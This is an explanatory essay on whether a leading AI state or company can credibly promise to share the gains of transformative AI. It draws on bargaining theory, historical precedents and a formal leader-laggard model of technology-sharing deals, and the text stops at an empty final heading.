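# Can a leading AI state or company be trusted to share the gains of transformative AI?

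## Who promises what, and to whom

Leading AI companies and governments have told the rest of the world that it will share in the gains from AI. In 2018 OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, published a charter whose first principle is "Broadly distributed benefits". In it, the company committed to using any influence it gains over the deployment of very advanced AI "to ensure it is used for the benefit of all". In February 2026, 90 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which opens with their belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

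If a farmer in Kenya or the finance ministry in Tokyo concluded in 2035 that no gains had been shared, what could either of them do?

The declaration gives the farmer nothing to claim. In it, the governments stated a belief and, on AI resources, only "take note" of a framework they called "voluntary and non-binding". The charter gives slightly stronger grounds for a claim. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the company's restructuring plans, argued that this form carried a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. But oversight lies with US state attorneys general, who kept it after the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*. The farmer would have to persuade one of them to take up the case, and then show what "the benefit of all" required OpenAI to hand over, though the charter specifies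 no amount or date.

OpenAI's charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Transformative AI is a broader term for AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Building it requires compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model without anyone's permission. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights), while others keep them private and sell access to the model over the internet.

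Here, a leader is the state or company that makes a promise, and a recipient is the state or people it is made to. The two leading states are the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Companies also count as leaders because they do most of the AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts US government spending on nondefence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024.

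The recipients of these promises differ in bargaining power. Middle powers, such as the UK, Japan, Korea and Canada, have economic or diplomatic weight but don't lead in frontier AI, the most advanced kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats them as advanced economies outside the two jurisdictions where companies develop frontier models. Most people live outside both the middle powers and those two jurisdictions, in low- and middle-income countries with much less to bargain with.

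How much any of them can rely on a promise depends on how far ahead the leader gets. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it can get its way against all others and keep that position, would no longer need anyone's consent. A deal that suited both sides at signing could then fail because the leader now had reason to break it. This is known as a commitment problem.

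Researchers disagree about whether AI can produce such a lead. The main reason for doubt is that rivals invest, imitate and catch up, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued in 2026 that the AI industry may become multipolar and fragmented, and harder for one or two actors to dominate. The main reason for worry is that a lead can reinforce itself. Better technology leads to wider use, which brings lessons that improve the technology and income that pays for more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled this process in two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. Across thousands of simulated combinations of assumptions, the follower sometimes caught up, and sometimes a modest early lead compounded into extreme dominance,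 even without a runaway process in which AI improves AI.

The model does not settle the argument, because it assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly, and because economic dominance is still some way short of being able to impose one's will on everyone else. But it gives recipients a reason to act early, since Sytsma also found that a follower's countermeasures work far better while the gap with the leader is small.

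### What a leader can share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the benefits that could be shared into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds, with a say in governance as a possible further form. A finer division is useful here because a leading state or company can take back some benefits more easily than others.

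| Shared good | What it might look like | What the leader can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash transfers, bigger aid budgets, a global fund | Stop future payments |
| Services | A diagnostic tool for clinics, a tutor for schools | Switch them off or raise the price |
| Model access | Subscriptions, a programming interface for local firms, open weights | Cut off accounts, but not recall published weights |
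| Compute | Cloud credits, a shared pool, chips shipped abroad | Cancel credits at once; shipped chips are harder to reach |
| Know-how | Training for engineers, data, details of training methods | Little, once people have learned it |
| Ownership | Shares in AI companies, with dividends | Change the law or the company's structure |
| Votes | Seats on governing bodies, a veto over deployment | Ignore the vote or leave the body |

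Much of this is of little use on its own. Chips require engineers, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. Price is also a barrier. In January 2025 the standard paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and Dennis and colleagues estimate that a year's subscription came to at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries.

Benefit sharing gives others income, services or access without much changing who holds power, while power sharing gives them control, capability or votes that change their position relative to the leader. Power sharing requires the leader to give up more, but it leaves recipients with some means of responding if the leader breaks its promise. A rival is unlikely to give up its own AI programme in return for access to services alone.

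The line between sharing benefits and sharing power blurs in practice. For example, a government might supply land and electricity for a national data centre, while a foreign company installs the chips and runs its own model there. Citizens get a fast service and the state gets some jobs and tax revenue, all of which are shared benefits. It is less clear whether the state also gains power. It could send police to seize the chips in a dispute, but their value to the state would depend on whether local engineers can run the machines, whether the company can lock or delete the weights from abroad, and where the spare parts come from. One test is whether the hospitals' AI would still work the day after the company stopped cooperating. If so, the state has acquired some power; otherwise, it was renting a service and hosting the building.

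A large enough payment can also give the recipient power. An irrevocable payment worth a tenth of national income every year would let a poor country buy chips or allies of its own.

### Why a leader would share at all

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing into three groups, of which the most familiar is growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise productivity and improve public services where they live. But by default the gains may go mainly to rich countries with the hardware and connectivity to use it. Automation could even set poorer countries back by eroding their advantage in labour-intensive work.

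A different motive is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Providing cheap services may be the wrong way to serve this goal, since it can deepen dependence.

A leader may also have geopolitical reasons to share. Sharing can reward countries that accept safety standards, make losing the AI race less frightening so that rivals take fewer risks, spread defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or win allies and customers. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*, called for exporting the country's "full AI technology stack" and described failure to do so as an "unforced error". China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists "shared benefits" among its three fundamental principles.

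A self-interested promise to share can be credible, because a leader doesn't need to be forced to share for as long as it benefits from doing so. But a state that gives others access to win diplomatic support loses that reason once it no longer needs the support, though it might find another. Dennis and colleagues suggest that even an extremely dominant United States might share with its competitors on restricted terms, to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. They also warn that a leader could renege after recipients had planned around the benefits, leaving them worse off than before, or could threaten to cut access unless recipients changed their policies.

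Present generosity is also weak evidence of future generosity. In 2024 an American-led partnership pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries, less than a thousandth of what private investors put into AI in the United States that year.

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that sharing led by the United States and China is likely to entrench those two powers even if they keep their promises, because recipients must choose a supplier and then depend on it. They compare this to the use of foreign aid for influence, but note that middle powers supply fewer AI resources than they do aid, so recipients have fewer alternatives. As a precedent, they cite countries that provided genetic material for research and usually failed to receive a fair share of the resulting medical products. The essay is brief and argues largely by analogy,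 so it establishes only a risk of entrenchment. But Dennis and colleagues concede the central point, noting that a leader may see a recipient's dependence as a success even when it looks like a harm to the recipient. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that recipients find a state with market leverage, such as India, to make demands for them.

There is also a case for sharing that does not rest on the leader's interests. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not anybody promised it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers. They offer five arguments:

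- **Human rights.** People are entitled to basics such as food, health and education, and so to technology where it is the best feasible way of securing them. This claim runs out once people have the basics.
- **Beneficence.** If someone can do enormous good at little cost, they ought to. Critics can answer that building frontier AI is anything but cheap; the reply is that cost should be weighed against the size of the gain.
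- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times likelier to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Nobody earns that difference, and technology is a strong lever for reducing it.
- **Common knowledge.** AI grows out of a stock of ideas that people built up over millennia. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that those who passively receive a public good need not pay for it, but AI developers are not passive: they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale to train their models.
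- **Global institutions.** The world economy runs on coercive rules that leave many people badly off, and those who profit from it share a duty to repair the damage.

Inventors could still receive larger rewards, because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only a claim to exclusive benefit. They leave open how much each person should get and how, so free access, ordinary sales and redistributed profits would all be acceptable if people really gained. The duty falls on states in some of the theories they discuss and directly on companies in others, and it can pass to whoever is able to help when others fail. This gives leaders a reason to make promises and gives others grounds for complaint if they make none, but the Kenyan farmer still could not enforce the duty in court.

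### Forecasts, intentions, offers and obligations

Much of what leaders publish about sharing the gains of AI is not a promise, and some of it is a forecast. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), writing as head of OpenAI, expected that people with easy access to powerful AI would "massively improve quality-of-life for everyone". If they do not, his forecast will have been wrong, but he will not have broken a promise. Altman also suggests that governments "may need to consider new economic models" to spread the gains, which leaves the work to governments that have not agreed to do it.

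An intention goes further, because it concerns the speaker's own conduct. Six weeks later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" among OpenAI's main goals. If a company abandons a goal, people may fairly think less of it, but they cannot claim that it owes them what it aimed to provide. Altman had also left room for OpenAI's principles to change, committing only to be transparent about when, how and why they do.

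A conditional offer has the form "we will do this if you do that". For example, a leader might offer model access to any state that adopts certain safety rules. Until a state accepts, the leader can withdraw the offer without breaking its word. Once the state has accepted and done its part, the leader owes it the access.

To tell whether an obligation has been broken, people need to know who owes what to whom, when it falls due and who decides. The New Delhi sentence about humanity sharing the benefits creates no obligation, because it only states a belief about how AI's promise is best realised. OpenAI did write "We commit" in its charter, but to an aim so broad that the company could claim to be meeting it under almost any policy. Another passage is much more specific. If a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with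 it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". An outsider could at least recognise a breach of that commitment, but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and appointed nobody outside the company to judge whether a rival qualified.

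## Why a promise loses force as the promiser gains power

An outside judge would have made OpenAI's charter easier to enforce, but only while the company stood to lose something by defying the judge. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to defy anyone and lose almost nothing. The argument that its promises would then fail has four steps. First, a dominant leader loses little by breaking its word. Second, it gains by breaking it, because it keeps whatever it would have handed over. Third, it will therefore break its word. Fourth, recipients can predict this, so they will not give up anything valuable today in exchange for the promise.

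In an example with invented numbers, a leader promises to transfer 10 units of wealth a year to the rest of the world. Today the recipients could punish a broken promise by withholding chipmaking equipment and closing their markets. That would cost the leader 30 a year, more than the 10 it would save by defaulting, so it keeps the promise. Some years later the leader makes its own equipment and hardly needs foreign customers, and the same measures would cost it only 3. Defaulting would now leave it 7 a year better off, even if it made the promise honestly.

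This assumes the leader cares only about its own wealth. If it values each unit that recipients get at 0.8 of a unit of its own, giving away 10 units has a net cost of 2. That is less than the penalty of 3, so it keeps the promise. With these numbers, any value above 0.7 would be enough. Before it took the lead, it would have kept the promise even with no concern for anyone else, so gaining power has increased the goodwill required to keep the promise.

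### Why rivals fail to strike deals they both want

Political scientists developed this argument to explain wars. War destroys wealth, so there is usually some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two obstacles that can keep even rational governments from reaching one. They may hide their strength or their willingness to fight, or they may be unable to commit to the deal. In the paper's model of the commitment problem, one state is about to grow stronger. It would like to promise to keep its later demands modest, but once it is stronger it will do better by demanding more, and there is no authority above states to stop it. The other state may therefore attack while it still can, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later.

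Neither state in the model is especially greedy, and each understands the other's motives perfectly. Recipients can therefore distrust a leader without thinking badly of it. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, which might have wanted to assure Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. A stronger Russia would have been tempted to push anyway, and Fearon thinks the deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that this made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it alone caused the First World War.

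Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows when such bargains collapse. Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100 over the coming years. Either can go to war to secure a share for good, but war destroys 20, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Suppose also that one of them is about to become strong enough to secure 75. After that it won't accept less than 75, so the most it can credibly promise its rival is 25, plus the little it can hand over before the shift. The rival can get 40 by fighting today, so it fights. If the rising state could secure only 55, it could leave its rival 45, and the rival would have no reason to fight.

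Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the rising state and its rival can each secure by force, B is the total value at stake, and δ is the weight both put on the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus from staying at peace. In the example, with δ close to 1, the shift is 35 and the surplus is 20.

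The condition applies to a single period, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the gain of 35 came in three roughly equal steps, with a new bargain at each, no step would exceed the surplus and the two sides would never have to fight, though the weaker side's share could still shrink each time. Similarly, an AI lead that grew slowly might weaken a promise through repeated renegotiation, while a sudden lead would break it.

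*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a state close to building superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of rivals attacking first. Most recipients of AI promises could not start such a war, but some can withhold other things a leader wants, for example by refusing to supply chipmaking tools or to restrain their own AI programmes. They too must choose between using that leverage now and trusting a promise.

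Fearon also found that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so makes its rivals less afraid of what it will do with the rest. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. The equivalent for AI is power sharing, which helps only if the leader cannot easily take back what it has shared.

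### The power to be sued

Nobody will make a deal with a leader that nobody can punish. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, and Schelling pointed out that a company nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. In his harsher example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both want the deal, but they may find no way to make the promise believable.

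Schelling suggested splitting a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment, and both can see the value of continued trust. A leader and a recipient could trade model access for safety measures in the same way. But the method works only while each side still wants the other's next instalment, so it fails if the leader pulls decisively ahead halfway through.

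He also warned that people must be able to see whether a promise has been kept. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for postwar Europe, announced that countries with especially sound policies would get more money and others less. But it had not set the amounts they would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and few found the plan plausible. A pledge to share "the benefits" of AI has the same defect unless it sets a baseline.

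### Costly signals

A leader can try to earn trust by making a sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might use such costly signals to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about a promise not to attack, but the reasons it gives for doubting that promise also apply to promises of money or access.

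One reason is the power shift, in which a penalty that matters today may become trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, as with the fall from 30 to 3 in the example above. The other is the type shift, in which new people come to power or the same people change their aims, possibly because dominance has come within reach. Recipients might therefore trust a president but refuse to rely on the president's successors. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back from a preventive war only if the chance of a well-meaning leader turning aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from that war divided by its loss from a later attack. If the rival would lose 10 from the war and 100 from the attack, it holds back only if that chance is at most one in ten.

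Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the leader incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the leader does later. The examples here are adapted to a promise to share.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation |
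| Sunk cost | Now | No | A large gift before any deal |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Upkeep of data centres it has built abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds in escrow |

Sunk and installment costs do little to make a promise of restraint credible. The leader bears them whatever it does later, so they do not change what it will want to do once it is dominant. They also do not distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. An aggressive leader plans to exploit its advantage later, so it has even more to gain from lulling its rivals and will bear any cost that a restrained leader would.

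This argument needs a small correction when the promise is to give. Suppose winning others' cooperation is worth 50 to a leader. A leader that plans to default and accept the penalty of 3 gains 47, so it would give up to 47 to be believed. A larger gift would distinguish it from a leader that values each unit given at 0.8, which loses only a fifth of what it gives. Very large gifts can therefore be evidence of a leader's values. But if the prize is lasting dominance, today's leaders do not have enough to give, and even a convincing gift would reveal nothing about their successors.

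Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change the leader's later incentives. But in Patell and Guest's model, both work only if the leader would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking the promise, and it could gain enormously by exploiting a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make breaking the promise very hard or impossible, but most of these need technology that does not yet exist.

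A promise to give is harder to keep than a promise not to attack, because it requires continuing action. A government can leave its neighbours alone by doing nothing, but to give 10 a year it has to find the money in every budget and get it to the right people, and it can fail through neglect as well as malice. An invasion is also unmistakable, whereas people can argue over whether a late payment or a slower version of a model breaks a promise. However, the leader has less to gain from breaking a promise to give. It would save only the transfer, which is worth far less than dominating the world, so a much smaller penalty could be enough to deter it.

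### Would a dominant leader really default?

Concern for its reputation may lead even a dominant leader to keep its promises, because a state that cheats one partner may find others unwilling to deal with it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) discusses how well this concern restrained kings who borrowed money. Medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts because they wanted to borrow again, but the major defaults tended to come when a second, usually more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars, a religious military order, in similar circumstances.

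Both kings could break their promises once they had another lender, even though neither had anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. AI that could replace foreign workers, suppliers or customers might likewise free a leader from its partners. North and Weingast add that rulers also defaulted when they were fighting for survival, since future loans meant little to a king who might not survive to need them. A state or company in a desperate AI race could break its promises for the same reason before it had won anything.

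A powerful promiser would probably still do some harm to its reputation by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest note that even an overwhelmingly strong United States might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, though they doubt that this preference would be enough on its own.

Uncertainty about the lead is a stronger restraint. The leader in the example defaults because it knows that the penalty has fallen to 3. If it thought there was a 30% chance that recipients could still impose the old loss of 30, its expected penalty would be about 11, and it would keep paying 10. The break-even point is about 26%. Sytsma's simulations produced both runaway leads and followers that caught up, so a real leader might stay unsure for a long time. Patell and Guest argue that uncertainty also affects rivals. Those who doubt that decisive dominance is possible, or that the United States will reach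 it, need much less reassurance, and may need it only until they catch up. Uncertainty therefore protects promises while the leader is still gaining power, but offers little protection in the case that worries recipients most, when the leader knows it has won.

Another reply is that the leader would gain little by breaking its promise. If AI makes it very rich, a tiny share of its output might transform everyone else's lives, and it would hardly miss the money. Suppose a 1% rise in income is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If the leader's citizens are 1,000 times richer than the recipients, an extra dollar does a recipient 1,000 times as much good as it does a citizen. The leader would then want to share as long as it cared about each recipient more than a thousandth as much as about each of its own citizens.

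This is the best reason for optimism about basic living standards, but it has limits. A leader with no concern at all for recipients would still give nothing, and one that saw them as enemies might pay to keep them poor. Some uses of wealth, such as military security and the pursuit of status, have no natural ceiling. And people in the richest countries already have dozens of times the income of people in the poorest, yet their governments typically give well under 1% of national income in aid.

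The effect of abundance on a promise also depends on how the promise is written. If the leader owes a fixed sum, growth makes that sum trivial, but as Patell and Guest point out, it does the same to any penalty set in today's money. If the leader owes a fixed share of its output, recipients get far more, but the temptation to default grows with the economy while a fixed penalty does not. In either case, the reply relies more on the leader's goodwill than on anyone's power to enforce the promise. A comfortable income also wouldn't give recipients any say over what the leader did next.

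Domestic politics might stop a leading state from defaulting. A legislature could refuse to cancel the payments, or voters could punish a president who dishonoured the country by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that such audience costs can make assurances credible. But they think it is unclear whether Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Cancelling transfers would nearly always seem to benefit the country, since the money could go to voters instead. Promises to allies, or programmes that employ people at home, would have more defenders.

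Leaders who sincerely want to share the gains could keep the promise even without a penalty for breaking it, as long as those values lasted. Suppose that each new government has a 10% chance of being one that would stop the payments. The promise then has about a 48% chance of surviving seven changes of government. Companies change their chief executives and owners too, and a promise about transformative AI might have to last for decades.

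Finally, foreseeing that a promise will be broken helps recipients only if they have something to withhold. The Dutch government can block exports of chipmaking machines until it gets better terms. A farmer in Kenya who sees that a promise will fail has nothing to withhold and can only hope that it is kept.

### Giving up power in order to be believed

If a promise fails because the promiser keeps the power to break it, one answer is to give up some of that power. The most famous example is the English Crown. Lenders had good reason to be wary of the seventeenth-century Stuart kings. The Crown borrowed £111,891 in 1604–5, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609. Later it extracted "forced loans" under threat. It also sold royal lands to cover its deficits, which reduced its later income and made it even more desperate for cash.

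In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II. They required the Crown to get Parliament's consent before altering its agreements, and they made judges independent of the king. North and Weingast argue that this made the government's promises credible because Parliament represented people with wealth, who did not want the state to confiscate it. The Crown could no longer default at will, and within nine years government borrowing had grown more than tenfold.

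North and Weingast admit that their account contains strong elements of "Whig" history, because it concentrates on the problems the winners were trying to solve. England was also at war with France for most of those nine years, so the government wanted to borrow more than it had in peacetime. Greater demand for loans cannot fully explain the increase in borrowing, since the Stuarts had also badly wanted loans and could not get them on acceptable terms. But the war makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from the new constitution.

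The larger difficulty for AI is that the Crown's opponents imposed these limits after winning a revolution. The Crown did not choose them at the height of its power to borrow more cheaply. The arrangement lasted because Parliament kept control over things the king needed. It protected the people Parliament represented, but the Kenyan farmer has no representative in Washington or Beijing.

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, elites in most Western countries gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did The West Extend The Franchise?*, argue that the elites did so to prevent revolution. Promising payments would not have been enough, because the threat of revolt comes and goes, and elites could stop paying once it passed. The vote let poorer citizens keep demanding redistribution after that. Powell counts this among the cases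 that his condition explains, because the poor are strong only briefly and must use that time to get something that lasts.

A vote can do this because it is harder to withdraw than a payment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) described institutions as "almost by definition persistent" in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared. But elites have sometimes taken votes back, and the two economists have modelled coups against democracy.

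Scholars also disagree about why elites extended the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argue that Britain's elites had reason to do so even without a threat of revolution. With few voters, politicians could win by handing out favours to small groups. A larger electorate pushed them towards public goods such as clean water and sanitation, which also benefited much of the elite. If Lizzeri and Persico are right, Britain is weaker evidence that people share power to make a promise believable, but better evidence that they share it when they expect to benefit. An AI leader would more easily see a benefit to itself in stopping a foreign pandemic than in paying for foreign pensions.

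Even if Acemoglu and Robinson are right that extending the vote made elites' promises credible, AI could weaken that mechanism. Nineteenth-century elites needed the new voters as workers and soldiers, so taking the vote back would have been dangerous. A leader whose machines did most of the work and fighting would have less to fear from the people it had promised to include. Foreign recipients would have even less leverage, since a seat on an international board doesn't let them remove the leader's government.

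The political scientist G. John Ikenberry applied a similar idea to relations between states in *After Victory* (2001), a book about settlements after major wars. A state that emerges far ahead of the others could dominate them, but this takes a lot of resources and its advantage will fade. Ikenberry argues that it can do better by setting up institutions that limit its own freedom of action. Weaker states accept its leadership because they have less reason to fear it, and the leader gets rules that will still serve it when it is weaker. Democracies find this easier because foreigners can watch their decisions and lobby their officials. His main example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to its allies through NATO and the institutions that managed the postwar economy.

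Sceptics can answer that the United States restrained itself largely because the Soviet Union gave it a reason to keep its allies happy. It also left itself ways out. It kept a veto in the UN Security Council, and when its promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold became too costly in 1971, President Nixon suspended it without their consent. Still, the alliances survived the end of the Soviet Union, so the Soviet rivalry cannot have been the only thing holding them together.

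In Ikenberry's account, a leading state accepts limits partly as insurance for the day when others catch up. This expectation of decline is the part of his account that applies least well to AI. A leader sure of keeping a decisive strategic advantage would not need that insurance, but one that thought it might lose its lead would have a reason to accept limits while other states still had something to offer in return.

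## Bargains a lagging state can enforce

A state that is behind in AI can offer to stop trying to catch up, and the leader may want that enough to share its gains in return. If the leader later stops sharing, the lagging state can start racing again. It doesn't need a court to punish the leader, but the threat can deter the leader only while the lagging state could still catch up, or do damage by trying.

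Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain mathematically in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because they see the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example. They marked the paper as a preliminary draft, and it seems not to have appeared in a journal, so its numbers are best read as illustrations.

### A race with a way out

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. Each state's AI knowledge is measured in discoveries, and the gap between them is how many more discoveries the leader has. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both states.

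Each discovery brings in a steady income. The leader gets all of that income if only it has the discovery, and the two states split it if both do. At a point neither state can predict, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI. In every later period, the state that reaches it first receives a prize and the other suffers a loss, and neither has any further moves.

Without a deal, the two states generally race, though a laggard may drop out if it falls too far behind. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and both act as they would have without it. The leader is certain to finish first, and the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without doing its own research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because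 only one of them is experimenting.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery by the leader has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The deal would therefore last 25 periods on average. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and each state that does research causes accidents that reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period. The prize for finishing first is 1 per period and the loss for finishing second is 4. Both states give the next period a weight of 0.95 (the discount factor).

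The figures below follow from those numbers and leave out income from knowledge that each state already has. The leader's figures apply when it has just made a discovery and must decide whether to share it.

| Gap | Laggard accepts the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses, and a race follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 | Both cooperate |
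| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 | Leader defects |

Both sides keep the deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind has a good chance of overtaking the leader, so it prefers to race. At a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win a race that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

The laggard's −2.4 needs some explanation. With a discount factor of 0.95, receiving 1 in every later period is worth 19 today. A shared discovery earns the laggard 0.45 per period, or about 8.55 in total, while finishing second costs it 4 per period, or 76 in total. In each period under the deal, it can therefore expect

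0.4 × (0.9 × 8.55 − 0.1 × 76) − 0.25 ≈ −0.21

The laggard's payoffs over the periods before transformative AI arrives total −2.4. It therefore ends up slightly worse off than if AI progress had stopped on the day of signing, even when the leader keeps its word throughout. It accepts the deal because a race would be worse.

### Neither too close nor too far

Stafford and Trager use the term "Goldilocks effect" for this pattern, in which a deal is possible only at a middling gap. It arises when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that the laggard would keep doing research however far behind it was. It also requires high stakes, because the leader shares only if it is afraid of losing. If the loss from finishing second falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the leader would refuse the deal at every gap, even though the laggard would always accept it.

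When ordinary advances are less valuable, a large enough gap between the leader and the laggard always prevents a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. Avoiding a race lowers the risk of accidents, but often the laggard gives up and the leader shares none of the gains.

The exception is a laggard that has almost no chance of winning but might still do research for the sake of ordinary advances. If its accidents could do enough damage, the leader would keep sharing its gains to prevent them, no matter how far ahead it got. A state could then have some leverage without being a serious rival, but it would need an AI programme big enough to be dangerous, which Kenya does not have.

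It is hard to say whether the gap between the United States and China is one at which a deal would work. The range of such gaps can be narrow, and the model measures them in discoveries, while the available estimate is that American AI systems lead by about seven months, which does not translate into a number of discoveries.

### Why cash can fail where technology works

For some parameter values in the model, a cash deal works when a technology deal does not, and money seems simpler to share. But a leader that pays in cash keeps all its discoveries, so its technological lead grows and the laggard's threat to race weakens.

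Suppose a laggard ten discoveries behind would give up the race even without being paid, so the leader could safely stop paying once the gap reached ten. At a gap of nine, the laggard knows that one more discovery by the leader will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and has no reason to pay at nine. That gives the laggard a reason to race at eight, and so on back to the beginning. Paying everything at the start doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and race.

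Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the gap between leader and laggard constant. The laggard remains as dangerous as it was when the deal was signed, so the leader has the same reason to keep it satisfied. Stafford and Trager find that technology has this advantage over cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. If discoveries are rare, a cash deal can survive, since even its final stage would last a long time.

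Access to a finished model over the internet, which Stafford and Trager mention but don't model, would probably work more like cash. The laggard could use the technology without learning how it works, so its own ability to race would still decline. In the terms used earlier, the self-enforcing deal is one that shares power, while a deal that shares only benefits may unravel.

A technology-sharing deal can work without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. For some parameter values it would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, would not agree to share. But if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious harm, cheating is not worth the expense. In another extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two sides agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. This can work too, but a leader that has had a run of bad luck may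 have nothing to hand over when a transfer is due, and the deal then collapses because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

### The last discovery

The leader never shares the discovery that turns out to be transformative AI. That discovery ends the game, so the laggard can't respond by resuming the race. Nothing in the model would make the leader keep a promise to share the prize, either. The model therefore supports sharing before a leader gains decisive power, but gives no reason to expect it afterwards.

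The deal may also break down before then. Stafford and Trager find that the Goldilocks effect depends on each discovery having a low enough chance of being the last. If that chance rises from 10% to 30% in the example, with everything else unchanged, there is no gap at which both sides cooperate. A leader and a laggard that both believed transformative AI was close would have much less reason to keep a bargain than if they expected a long race.

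The laggard is more secure in what it has already received. In the model, it keeps earning income from shared discoveries forever, even after losing the race. That is plausible for know-how, although a dominant leader might find ways to stop the laggard's engineers from using it.

The model also leaves out war and sabotage. A leader able to cripple its rival's data centres with a cyberattack could remove the rival's threat to race long before developing transformative AI. The model also includes only two players, but in reality a third state might overtake a laggard that agreed to stop.

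### Withholding what the leader needs

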